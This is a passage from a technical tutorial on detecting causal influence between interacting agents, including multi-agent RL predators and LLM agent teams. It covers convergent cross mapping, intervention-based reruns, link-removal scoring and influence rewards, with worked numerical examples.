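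Next, the analyst can switch sampling on and repeat the same start with different random seeds. The spread between runs shows how much the random draws affect the series to be tested. This spread may differ between series from the same conversation. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of their debates between copies of one model with three seeds, the wording could vary from run to run, but the final messages were in comparable regions of the embedding space. Agents like these may be noisy from one sentence to the next and still follow a predictable path overall. A test on a slow measure of style would then have few innovations to use, and would also be exposed to the shared drift that led to wrong results in the tests on learners.

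To find out whether small differences grow, the analyst can make a tiny change to the start and count the steps until the outputs differ. Both runs should use the same random draws (or none), because otherwise sampling alone will separate them. Repeating this with a change one tenth the size helps to distinguish three explanations:

| Why the runs separate | Effect of a change one tenth the size |
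|---|---|
| The difference grows exponentially, at a rate of λ per step | A fixed delay of 2.3/λ steps, or 23 steps if λ is 0.1 |
| The difference stays the same size until a close call between tokens | About ten times as many steps |
| The runs use different random draws | No change |

The second row assumes that near-ties of every small size are about equally common. All three are averages, so each needs many pairs of runs. The changes also have to stay larger than the hardware's rounding error, or the analyst will measure that error instead of the effect of the changes. Most commercial services let the analyst change only the prompt. The analyst can then reword the prompt and plot D(t), but this is a cruder substitute because a rewording can't be made exactly ten times smaller.

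Finally, the analyst should check for lockstep by counting how often the two agents give the same output in the same round, and again with one log shifted by a round or two. Agents can agree often without synchronizing each other. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), copies of a model agreed more often at the lowest temperature, and two copies that use greedy decoding and the same prompt will write the same text without any contact. The analyst should therefore compare the count with one from agents given the same prompts in separate runs. If the connected agents agree much more often, the connection is probably responsible.

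When two agents synchronize, the most informative part of the log is the beginning, while they still differ. One run is unlikely to be enough, because this period is short and the agents' behaviour changes during it. The analyst can start the pair many times from different points, pool the early rounds by their position in the run, and build surrogates by swapping sources between runs.

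## Using cross mapping when separability fails

Granger causality and transfer entropy fail when the target's history already contains everything the source's log could add. *Cross mapping* uses this overlap as evidence of influence. If X drives Y, it leaves a trace in Y's behaviour that should be absent if X has no effect, so an analyst can test for influence by trying to estimate what X was doing from Y's history.

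To test whether X drives Y, the analyst therefore estimates X from Y, in the opposite direction to the influence. In an example from Sugihara and colleagues, an analyst can estimate past weather from a record of fish numbers because the weather affects the fish. Weather records are not enough to estimate fish numbers, which also depend on how many fish there were before.

### The steps of the method

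Sugihara and colleagues call their version *convergent cross mapping*. It relies on Takens' theorem, by which enough successive values of one variable usually reveal the state of a whole deterministic system. McCracken and Weigel (2014), in *Convergent Cross-Mapping and Pairwise Asymmetric Inference*, set out the calculation. To test whether X drives Y, the analyst would:

1. Describe each moment t by a *delay vector* of E values of Y, spaced τ steps apart: Y(t), Y(t−τ), …, Y(t−(E−1)τ).
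2. Find the E + 1 other moments whose delay vectors are closest to this one, at distances d₁, d₂ and so on, with d₁ the smallest.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight proportional to e^(−dᵢ/d₁), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Estimate X(t) as the weighted average of X's values at those moments.
5. Correlate the estimates with X's true values, then repeat everything with longer stretches of the record.

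Suppose E is 2 and the three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If X was 0.50, 0.54 and 0.46 at those moments, the estimate of X is 0.506.

"Convergent" refers to the last step. In a longer record the nearest neighbours are closer, so the estimates keep improving if Y contains information about X. A correlation that exists for some other reason tends to level off early. Sugihara and colleagues describe convergence as a necessary condition for causation, so finding it does not prove that X drives Y. The method also has no built-in threshold for what counts as a high correlation, so analysts need surrogates here too.

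### Two species that seem unrelated

The two simulated species of Sugihara and colleagues, whose correlation over 1,000 steps was 0.0054, follow rules that multiply out to:

X(t+1) = 3.8 X(t) [1 − X(t)] − 0.02 X(t) Y(t)

Y(t+1) = 3.5 Y(t) [1 − Y(t)] − 0.1 X(t) Y(t)

Cross mapping detects influence in both directions. The estimates of X from Y improve faster than those of Y from X, which fits the larger effect of X on Y (0.1 against 0.02). A Granger test would fail to detect Y's effect on X, because X's last two values already predict its next one.

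Rearranging the rules shows why a weak influence is harder to find:

Y(t) = [3.8 − 3.8 X(t) − X(t+1)/X(t)] / 0.02

X(t) = [3.5 − 3.5 Y(t) − Y(t+1)/Y(t)] / 0.1

Dividing by 0.02 multiplies any error in the brackets by 50, while dividing by 0.1 multiplies it by only 10. If Y had no effect on X, the first formula would divide by zero, so Y could not be estimated from X's history. McCracken and Weigel ran such a one-way case, with an effect of 0.32 from X to Y. Over 1,000 steps, the squared correlation was 0.97 for estimates of X from Y and 0.11 for estimates of Y from X. The 0.11 is above zero because Y partly follows X, but according to Sugihara and colleagues, such partial success does not grow with the length of the record.

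### Predators that share a prey

*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) applied cross mapping to AI agents. Three predators chased a prey around a bounded two-dimensional space. The prey had a 25% higher top speed and 33% greater acceleration, so a lone predator would have great difficulty catching it. All three predators received a reward whenever one of them touched the prey.

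The experiment compared three kinds of predator. Chasers accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored one another. Spring predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs tied their movements together. The learning predators were trained with MADDPG, an algorithm in which the network that evaluates each agent's actions also takes the other agents' actions as input. After 100,000 training episodes, Barton and colleagues switched learning off and recorded ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind.

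The time series were the predators' positions. Since every predator reacts to the prey, cross mapping could find a link between two predators that ignore each other. To prevent this, Barton and colleagues made one predator move like a double pendulum, chaotically and regardless of the prey. They then looked for traces of that motion in the other predators' movements.

| Predators | Mean reward per episode | Influence of the pendulum on the others |
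|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Springs | 4.29 | Strong |
| Learners | 13.70 | Very weak, perhaps slightly above the Chasers |

The learners caught the prey far more often than the Springs but showed almost no sign of responding to one another, so high rewards are poor evidence of teamwork. (The paper calls the rewards log-scaled, but its remark that the learners earned roughly ten times as much only fits ordinary values.)

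The replacement removes the prey as a common driver, but the pendulum can still influence the other predators indirectly, because the prey may flee from it and the predators then follow the prey. The Chasers' score suggests that this indirect influence was small. A more serious problem is that the learners had never trained with a partner that swung like a pendulum, so they may have ignored it even if they coordinated with partners that hunted normally.

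*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes using the cross-mapping score as a training signal, so that agents learn to coordinate directly. Rewarding such a score could easily teach agents a shared habit instead of teamwork. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure, the mutual information between two predators' moves in the same situation. On the study's larger grid, some predators broke ties between equally valued moves by taking the first move on a list, which was to the right. Their moves had higher mutual information than those of predators that broke ties at random in all 12 comparisons, yet they did not coordinate by the study's other measures.

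### How the direction can come out wrong

If X drives Y strongly enough, Y simply follows X. Y can then be estimated from X's history, as well as X from Y's, so a one-way influence looks two-way. Sugihara and colleagues say that analysts must rule out this synchronization before concluding that influence runs both ways. This is a serious restriction for agents, because Jones's coupled loops could synchronize when each took less than 5% of its input from the other.

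A random source can even reverse the result. In the coin game, X tosses a fair coin each round and Y repeats the last toss 90% of the time. Y's moves up to the present contain no information about X's present toss, so the estimate of X from Y fails. X's delay vector, however, contains the toss that Y has just copied. With moves coded as 1 and −1, X's history estimates Y with a correlation of up to 0.8, which would usually be taken to mean that Y drives X. If the analyst shifts the series to allow for the delay, both directions give a correlation of 0.8. Transfer entropy correctly finds influence only from X to Y.

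Noise also causes problems in less extreme cases. McCracken and Weigel tested a sine wave, X, and a second series, Y, equal to X's previous value times a constant, plus noise. Only X drove Y, but which series appeared to be the stronger driver depended on the size of the constant and the amount of noise.

McCracken and Weigel found the same problem in a simple electrical circuit without noise. The voltage drives the current, but the comparison identified the voltage as the driver at some frequencies and the current at others. This is probably because both settle into sine waves of the same period, so each can be estimated almost perfectly from the other and the result depends on a tiny difference. They suggest measuring instead how much an estimate of a series from its own delay vector improves when one value of the other series is added. This method, *pairwise asymmetric inference*, identified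 the right driver in all their examples. However, its differences can be very small (0.0003 in the one-way species example), and they leave open how to account for one series being easier to estimate from itself than the other.

A two-way influence can also look one-way because one series is a poor record of the whole system. *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this in the Rössler system, a set of three equations with chaotic behavior. Two of its variables are dynamically coupled, but the cross-mapping score is high in one direction and low in the other.

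Symmetry is one reason cross mapping can miss an influence. In the Lorenz system, the third variable's history does not determine the signs of the first two, so cross mapping misses part of the link. *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a clustering method to restore the lost symmetry, which recovered the two-way influence in its examples. Agents' logs can have a similar defect. If there are two possible answers and a log records only whether an agent changed its answer, swapping the answers throughout leaves the log the same, so nobody can tell from the log which answer the partner was giving.

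### Common drivers and indirect links

Sugihara and colleagues present cross mapping as a way to distinguish interaction from a shared influence. In one simulation, two fish populations that did not interact were correlated because they lived in the same environment, but the cross-mapping estimates did not converge. The method gave a similar result for Californian sardines and anchovies, whose catches have tended to peak at different times. Each species' record contained information about sea temperature but not about the other species.

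Even with this protection, Butler and colleagues warn in their tutorial, a strong unrecorded driver can produce false links between unrelated variables. If the driver almost completely determines both X and Y, one can estimate the driver's state from Y's history and then estimate X from that state. Two agents that mostly follow the same live price would be in this position.

Indirect influence is a separate problem, because if X drives Z and Z drives Y, Y's history can contain a trace of X. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Partial cross mapping eliminates indirect causal influences*, make two estimates of X. One comes straight from Y. For the other, the analyst estimates Z from Y and then X from the estimated Z. *Partial cross mapping* measures how closely the direct estimate matches X after removing what the indirect estimate accounts for. With r for the correlation between X and its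 direct estimate, s for the correlation between X and its indirect estimate, and q for the correlation between the two estimates, the score is:

score = |r − s q| / √[(1 − s²)(1 − q²)]

If r and s are both 0.9 and q is 0.97, the score is 0.25, so most of the influence seems to pass through Z. If r is 0.9 but s and q are both 0.5, the score is 0.87, which suggests a direct link.

Leng and colleagues tested this on three simulated species with a little noise, using 100 stretches of 1,000 steps each. With a threshold of 0.5, ordinary cross mapping produced false direct links in a chain and in a loop, and the partial version excluded them. The partial version needs a record of the agent in the middle, and Leng and colleagues exclude strongly coupled, synchronized systems.

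### Comparing how the states move

A cross-mapping correlation can be high even when the estimates are only roughly right. *Tangent Space Causal Inference* (Butler, Waxman and Djurić, 2024) therefore compares the directions in which the two systems are moving. The method learns a function that converts Y's delay vectors into X's. The function's derivative then converts the velocity of Y's delay vector into a predicted velocity for X. For example, if X is the square of Y, and Y is at 3 and rising by 0.1 per second, X should be rising by 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 per second.

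The score is the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual velocities. It is 1 when they always point the same way and about zero when they are unrelated. In a simulation where one double pendulum drove two others, the scores for the real links were 0.92 and 0.61, compared with 0.75 and 0.58 for cross mapping with the same kind of neural network. The scores for the four absent links were all below 0.08. The method also seemed to handle synchronization better, though it too will fail if the influence is strong enough.

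It assumes that the series come from differential equations, so that each has a velocity at every moment. Positions of robots or simulated predators meet this condition, but sequences of messages or moves in a repeated game do not.

### A version that uses only the past

Ordinary cross mapping searches the whole record for neighbours, including moments after the one it is estimating. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causalized convergent cross-mapping and its approximate equivalence with directed information*, restrict the search to earlier moments. They argue that for stationary Gaussian series in a long record, the resulting correlation ρ is related to directed information:

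average directed information per step ≈ −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

In brain scans from 30 people, the estimates followed this curve after rescaling. In simulations with added noise, the results were reliable when the signal had at least about 30 times the power of the noise.

Deng and colleagues use the label "X to Y" for the estimate of Y from X's history, but Sugihara and colleagues would take that estimate as evidence that Y drives X. An analyst who uses one group's software with the other's interpretation will reverse the direction of every inferred influence.

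The formula also cannot hold for every Gaussian pair. Suppose Y keeps 90% of its previous value and adds fresh noise, while X repeats Y's last value. X has no influence on Y and adds no information beyond Y's own history, so the directed information from X to Y is zero. But X's history estimates Y with a correlation of up to 0.9, which the formula converts into as much as 1.2 bits. The reading of Sugihara and colleagues is correct in this example, since Y does drive X. In the coin game, the other reading gives the right direction. The difference matters because directed information accounts for the target's own history and the cross-mapping score does not.

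### How well AI agents suit the method

Most agent logs are too short for cross mapping. The experiments in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* last ten steps, which give only eight delay vectors when E = 3 and τ = 1. Each vector needs four neighbours from the other seven, so some of the four may not be close to it. Deng and colleagues found that even 192 brain measurements were too few for convergence. They interpolated to get 383 points, but this added no new measurements. A better remedy is to pool runs, as Leng and colleagues did when they joined ten runs of 21 values for each gene. The analyst should then discard delay vectors that straddle two runs.

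Cross mapping is harder to apply to agents whose contexts keep growing. A neighbour is useful only if the system was in nearly the same state at that moment, and an agent that rereads its whole conversation is in a new state every turn. Its stance label may return to an earlier value even though the text behind it is completely different. Agents whose prompts contain only the last few messages are more likely to revisit similar states.

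Learning changes the rule that links one state to the next. *Bivariate partial mapping for detecting causality in complex non-autonomous system* (2026) explains that a time-varying rule acts like a common driver and can stop the estimates from converging. It proposes a partial form of cross mapping as a remedy and tests it on mathematical examples. Freezing the agents before recording, as both predator studies did, is simpler where possible. The result then describes how the trained agents respond to each other, but not how they influenced each other's learning.

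Cross mapping is poorly suited to sampled text because its theory assumes a mostly deterministic system. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) models a network of language-model agents as linked random processes. In this model, each agent's context includes its neighbours' responses, and a random draw decides which agent replies next. This randomness supplies the innovations that transfer entropy uses, but it is noise for cross mapping.

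Averaging many conversations may make the pattern more regular. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) finds that single conversations between models vary a great deal, but that combining many reveals Markovian dynamics, in which the next state depends only on the present one. But averaging also removes the random differences between conversations that would show whether one agent responded to a particular message from another. Cross mapping seems better suited to agents that exchange continuous values under fixed rules for thousands of steps, such as simulated robots or Jones's loops when they aren't synchronized.

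When agents choose among a few discrete moves, the calculation also needs changing. Many delay vectors will be identical, which makes d₁ zero and the weights undefined. The analyst can average over all the identical histories instead, but this is close to the table of counts that transfer entropy already uses.

### Choosing between the tests

*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) compared several methods on 17 systems. Convergent cross mapping identified the links correctly in six systems, conditional transfer entropy in 14 and conditional Granger causality in five. Cross mapping succeeded on the logistic systems of Sugihara and colleagues but failed on both random systems with delayed influence. All three methods failed on the two synchronized systems. The systems were chosen to demonstrate the paper's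 own method, which succeeded on all 17, so these counts are not error rates.

Transfer entropy also succeeded on the logistic systems, even though in theory it should be zero there for an exact record. This is probably because practical estimates group nearby values, which restores innovations as rounding does. Near-determinism alone therefore does not justify switching to cross mapping.

In the table below, the lengths are rough guides based on the examples so far:

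| Noise or determinism | Length | Drift | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices among a few moves | Hundreds of rounds | Little | Transfer entropy from counts |
| Noisy continuous values, roughly linear influence | Dozens of rounds if the influence is strong, hundreds if weak | Little | Linear Granger test |
| Nearly deterministic continuous values, weak or moderate influence | About 1,000 steps | Little | Convergent cross mapping, or the partial version if a recorded third agent may carry the influence |
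| Smooth, nearly deterministic motion, sampled often | About 1,000 steps | Little | Tangent space causal inference |
| Random choices by agents that are still learning | Thousands of rounds | Slow | Transfer entropy with surrogates shuffled within blocks |
| Sampled text | 10 to 20 turns in each of many conversations | Similar stages in every conversation | Semantic transfer entropy, with surrogates swapped between conversations |
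| Deterministic choices among a few moves | Any | Any | None of these tests; intervene instead |
| Synchronized agents | Any | Any | None after they synchronize; pool the early rounds of many runs or intervene |

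## Confirming influence by intervention

An engineer can often restore a team of AI agents to its state just before a message was sent, then block, replace or resample that message and let the team continue. Economists and ecologists can't rerun a year with one event removed.

According to *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for such a rerun to be exact, everything that affects what happens next must be either restored from the record or drawn afresh from the same probability distribution. This includes tool results, stored memory and decisions about which agent speaks next. If an agent reads a website that has changed since the original run, the rerun is no longer guaranteed to be exact. Tools that act on the real world are a further problem because a rerun could repeat their effects, such as by issuing a second refund. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) replaces such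 tools with mock ones.

### The procedure

1. **Choose the link and the outcome.** The target's next action shows whether the source influenced it. The team's final result shows whether that influence mattered.

2. **Hold everything else fixed.** Keep the same prompts, models, temperature and other channels. If the source can also reach the target through a shared file, blocking its messages tests only the messages.

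3. **Choose a replacement.** This could be a neutral phrase, or another message that the same agent might have written at that point.

4. **Run both versions many times with different random seeds.** Rerun the team with the original message too, instead of relying on the original run. Engineers usually investigate failures, and a failed run may succeed the second time by luck.

5. **Compare the distributions of outcomes.** Report the difference between the two arms with a confidence interval.

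Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used this kind of replacement to test how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They took conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit, replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's later messages. Most replacements did not change the score. But in 48.4% of the failed conversations they selected from tasks with a right or wrong result, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

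That figure overstates the effect of the replacements, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed on a retry. Li and colleagues therefore replayed some conversations unedited, using one of their five models, and the edited versions still did better on average. To check whether shortening the history was responsible, they replaced all the earlier replies in two ways. Scores rose by 0.069 when each reply became a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the reply's original length.

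### Flipping one move in the copying pair

The two agents that always copy each other's last move show most clearly what an intervention adds. Suppose X starts with C (cooperate) and Y with D (defect), and an engineer changes X's third move from C to D:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original run | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Y, original run | D | C | D | C | D | C |
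| X, after the change | C | D | **D** | D | D | D |
| Y, after the change | D | C | D | D | D | D |

Changing one move is certain to change Y's fourth move, even though the transfer entropy with two steps of history is zero. The original log could equally have come from two agents that ignore each other and alternate. The intervention rules out that explanation, which no amount of further observation could do.

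In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) turn this kind of intervention into a measure in bits. They imagine cutting the link from X to Y and instead feeding Y random moves, drawn with the same overall frequencies as X's. The strength of the link is how far the cut changes the joint distribution of X's move and Y's reply. Over many runs of the copying pair with random starts, two combinations of move and reply each have probability ½ before the cut, and all four each have probability ¼ after it. The strength is therefore log₂(½ / ¼), or 1 bit.

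If each copy fails with probability e, the strength is 1 − h(e), where h(e) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e. At a failure rate of 1%, the strength is 0.92 bits, while the transfer entropy is 0.06 bits. Unlike transfer entropy, the strength falls steadily as the agents get worse at copying.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* found a similar gap in a larger system, a row of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. From each cell to the one on its right, the average transfer entropy was 0.08 bits and the interventional measure was 0.52 bits. Transfer entropy was low because much of the row repeats a regular pattern, so a cell's own history predicts its next state almost perfectly, even though changing its neighbour would still change that state.

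### Removing one link at a time

In August 2026, *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* applied removal to every link in a team, to find out which links the team could do without. For each link, the method runs the team five times with the link and five times without it, then calculates two quantities:

task effect = max(0, success rate with the link − success rate without it)

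semantic effect = max(0, entropy without the link − entropy with it)

The entropy here is *semantic entropy*. The method groups final answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy, in nats, of the groups' shares of the five answers. This entropy is zero when all five agree. The method then divides the semantic effect by its maximum, ln 5, and scores the link as 0.8 times the task effect plus 0.2 times the normalized semantic effect.

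Suppose a team gives the right answer in all five runs with a link. Without it, the team gives the right answer in only three runs and the same wrong answer in the other two. The task effect is 0.4. The entropy of the answers rises from 0 to 0.673, which is 0.42 of the maximum. The link therefore scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.40.

Testing every link for every new question would take a lot of computation, so the study trained a small network on 40 questions from each of six benchmarks to predict which links and agents to keep. Using its predictions, the study removed a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents from teams built by four methods. The teams used 20% to 26% fewer tokens, and average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, though it fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of method and benchmark. Most of the saving came from removing agents. In the one set of teams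 where the study also tested removing only links, removing a quarter of them saved less than 2% of tokens.

These results support the pruning method more than they support any individual link's score. If a team answers a question correctly 80% of the time and a link is useless, a test with five runs with the link and five without it will still show a lower success rate without it about a third of the time. Since the method sets negative effects to zero, chance gains don't offset these chance drops, and the useless link's measured task effect averages about 0.1.

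One of the paper's examples shows how easily sampling variation can be mistaken for influence. The problem was to find how many apps someone deleted from a phone. The full team answered 47, and the team without its "Programming Expert" gave the correct answer, 3. But the "Mathematical Analyst" also switched from 47 to 3, and it had read only the question in both runs, so removing the Programming Expert can't have caused that switch. The paper does warn that the two runs were sampled independently.

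The paper calls its measure Granger-style because, like Granger's test, it measures what is lost without a source's information. Granger's test removes that information from the analyst's prediction and leaves the agents' logged behaviour unchanged, while the link-removal method removes it from the target agent, which may then act differently. Janzing and colleagues describe this as the difference between ignoring a link and cutting it. In the perfect copying pair, ignoring the link does not worsen the analyst's prediction, but the link-removal method gives the link a strength of 1 bit.

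The methods also differ in outcome, since Granger's test predicts the target's next value and this method scores the team's final answer. A message could completely change what the target writes and still score zero if the team reaches the same answer.

### Rewarding agents for their influence

Researchers were using interventions to measure influence between learning agents well before language-model teams became common. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for changing what others did. For agent k acting in state s, the reward is:

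c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, s) p(ãₖ | s) ]

The outer sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution describes j's action given what k actually did. The second averages j's distribution over the actions ã that k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the two distributions.

Suppose k cooperates 90% of the time and j copies k's move 90% of the time. Overall, j cooperates 82% of the time. If k cooperates, j's probability of cooperating rises to 90%, and the reward is 0.04 bits. If k defects, it drops to 10%, and the reward is 1.79 bits. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1.79, or 0.21 bits, which is the mutual information between the two moves. Jaques and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, given the state.

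The measure therefore shares a weakness with transfer entropy. If k always takes the same action in a given state, the two distributions are identical and the reward is zero, even if j would react strongly to a different action.

In the basic version, influence could run only one way, because the influencing agents moved first in each round and could influence only agents that did not receive the reward. Later experiments in the same paper removed this restriction by measuring the effect of one agent's action or message on another's action in the next round. Each agent learned to predict the other agents' behaviour so that it did not need access to their networks.

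In two games where five agents shared a limited supply of apples, groups with the influence reward collected more than groups without it. One agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so its movements revealed apples that another agent couldn't see. But the influence reward doesn't depend on whether the influence helps anyone, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways.

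*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reducing the reward when the team's prospects get worse. It also compares several future steps instead of one, since giving way to a teammate may help only later. On average, it outperformed leading earlier methods by 26.9% on one group of benchmarks and 10.1% on another. However, a learned model predicts both futures, so its errors can affect the measured influence. Rerunning the real agents avoids this problem.

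### Blank messages and duplicate links

Blocking a message can put the target in a situation that never normally occurs. For example, an agent instructed to check a colleague's plan may behave strangely if the plan is blank. Chen and colleagues prove that such situations can bias the estimated value of a message, and that more reruns don't reduce the bias. They instead draw several messages that the same agent could have written at that point, and continue the run from each.

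Replacing an agent's message with a blank tests whether it matters that the agent contributes at all, while redrawing the message tests only whether it matters which of its likely messages the agent sent. If a reviewer would approve a design every time, redrawing its message will show no effect, even though the team may depend on that approval.

Duplicate links cause a different error. Suppose two reviewers report the same bug and the coder fixes it if either report arrives. Blocking either report alone changes nothing, so both links look useless. Blocking both leaves the bug in place. The link-removal study would not detect this because it scores links one at a time. Testing pairs of links would reveal it, but a team with 20 links has 190 pairs to test.

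*Shapley values* divide the credit by adding the links one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each link contributes when it is added. In the example, whichever report comes first contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, so each gets one half. Shah estimates these values from a random sample of orders. In an artificial test where a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, the steps received 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split, but real agent failures seldom have a known answer to check against.

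### Direct and total effects

In the copying pair, changing one move altered Y's next move and then, through feedback, half of all later moves. The *direct effect* is the change that the source's message itself produces in the target. The *total effect* also includes everything that follows as the agents respond to each other.

Feedback can make the direct and total effects very different. Suppose each agent's next value is half its partner's last value plus noise. Raising X once by one unit directly raises Y by 0.5 in the next round. That increase in Y then raises X, which raises Y again, so the total increase in Y over all later rounds is 0.5 / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.67. If each agent's next value is instead 0.9 times its partner's last value plus noise, the direct effect is 0.9 and the total is about 4.7.

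The engineer can measure the total effect by letting both agents continue freely, or isolate the direct effect by replaying the source's later messages as recorded. Li and colleagues did something similar by replaying the user's messages, which excludes any effect that comes from the user responding differently. However, a recorded message may no longer make sense as a reply. The total effect is usually more useful for fixing a failure, and the direct effect for finding out which agents respond to which.

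Redrawing a message also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant message look important. Suppose an agent greets a customer and later makes a bad decision by chance. Redrawing the greeting also redraws the decision, so the outcome often improves. Shah avoids this by blaming the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. Another solution is a control arm that keeps the greeting and redraws only what follows. If both arms improve equally, the greeting made no difference.

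Agents that are sensitive to small changes in their input need one more control. In the greedy committees of Shimao and colleagues, rewording a question could change the recommendation. If blocking a message changes the outcome of such a committee, the cause may be the committee's sensitivity to any change. The engineer can check this by replacing the message with several paraphrases. If these change the outcome as often as blocking does, the result is only weak evidence that the message's content mattered.

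### How many reruns a comparison needs

Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time, and blocking a link would reduce this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the approximate number of runs in each arm is:

n = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² = 385

A slightly more careful formula gives 388, so the engineer should plan for about 390 runs per arm, or 780 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

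| Success rate without the link | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,530 |
| 50% | 390 |
| 40% | 97 |
| 30% | 42 |

Measuring the target's next action can require far fewer runs. In the earlier example, Y adopts X's choice of database 95% of the time. Making X name the other database would reduce the share of runs in which Y picks the original database from 95% to 5%. A handful of runs would probably be enough to detect this drop.

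Final results are especially uninformative about early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues drew four alternatives for the first message and continued the run four times from each. They split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The correlation fell mainly because the choice of first message made less difference to the final result in longer chains.

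Reruns take fewer messages than full runs because the engineer repeats only what comes after the change. In the two-agent chain, trying two first messages with four continuations each takes 10 messages, while eight full runs take 16.

### When to test the log instead

Some logged runs can't be repeated because the provider has withdrawn the model, the agents belong to other people, or their actions have changed the outside world. Reruns are also too slow for live monitoring, where an alarm that has to wait for hundreds of them is of little use. An observational test can at least identify suspicious links while the agents are still working.

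Observational tests can also reduce the number of links to test by intervention. A team of ten agents has 90 directed pairs. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% for any of them, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 910 runs per arm, or 83,000 in total including a shared control arm. If a test on separate logs first narrows the list to five pairs, the engineer needs about 580 runs per arm, or 3,500 in total. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) takes a related approach, predicting from the log which events would have the largest effects and using reruns only to check the predictions.

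A shortlist based only on high transfer entropy would leave out pairs like the two copying agents, so the engineer should also add any pair in which the target's history predicts the source's latest move well.
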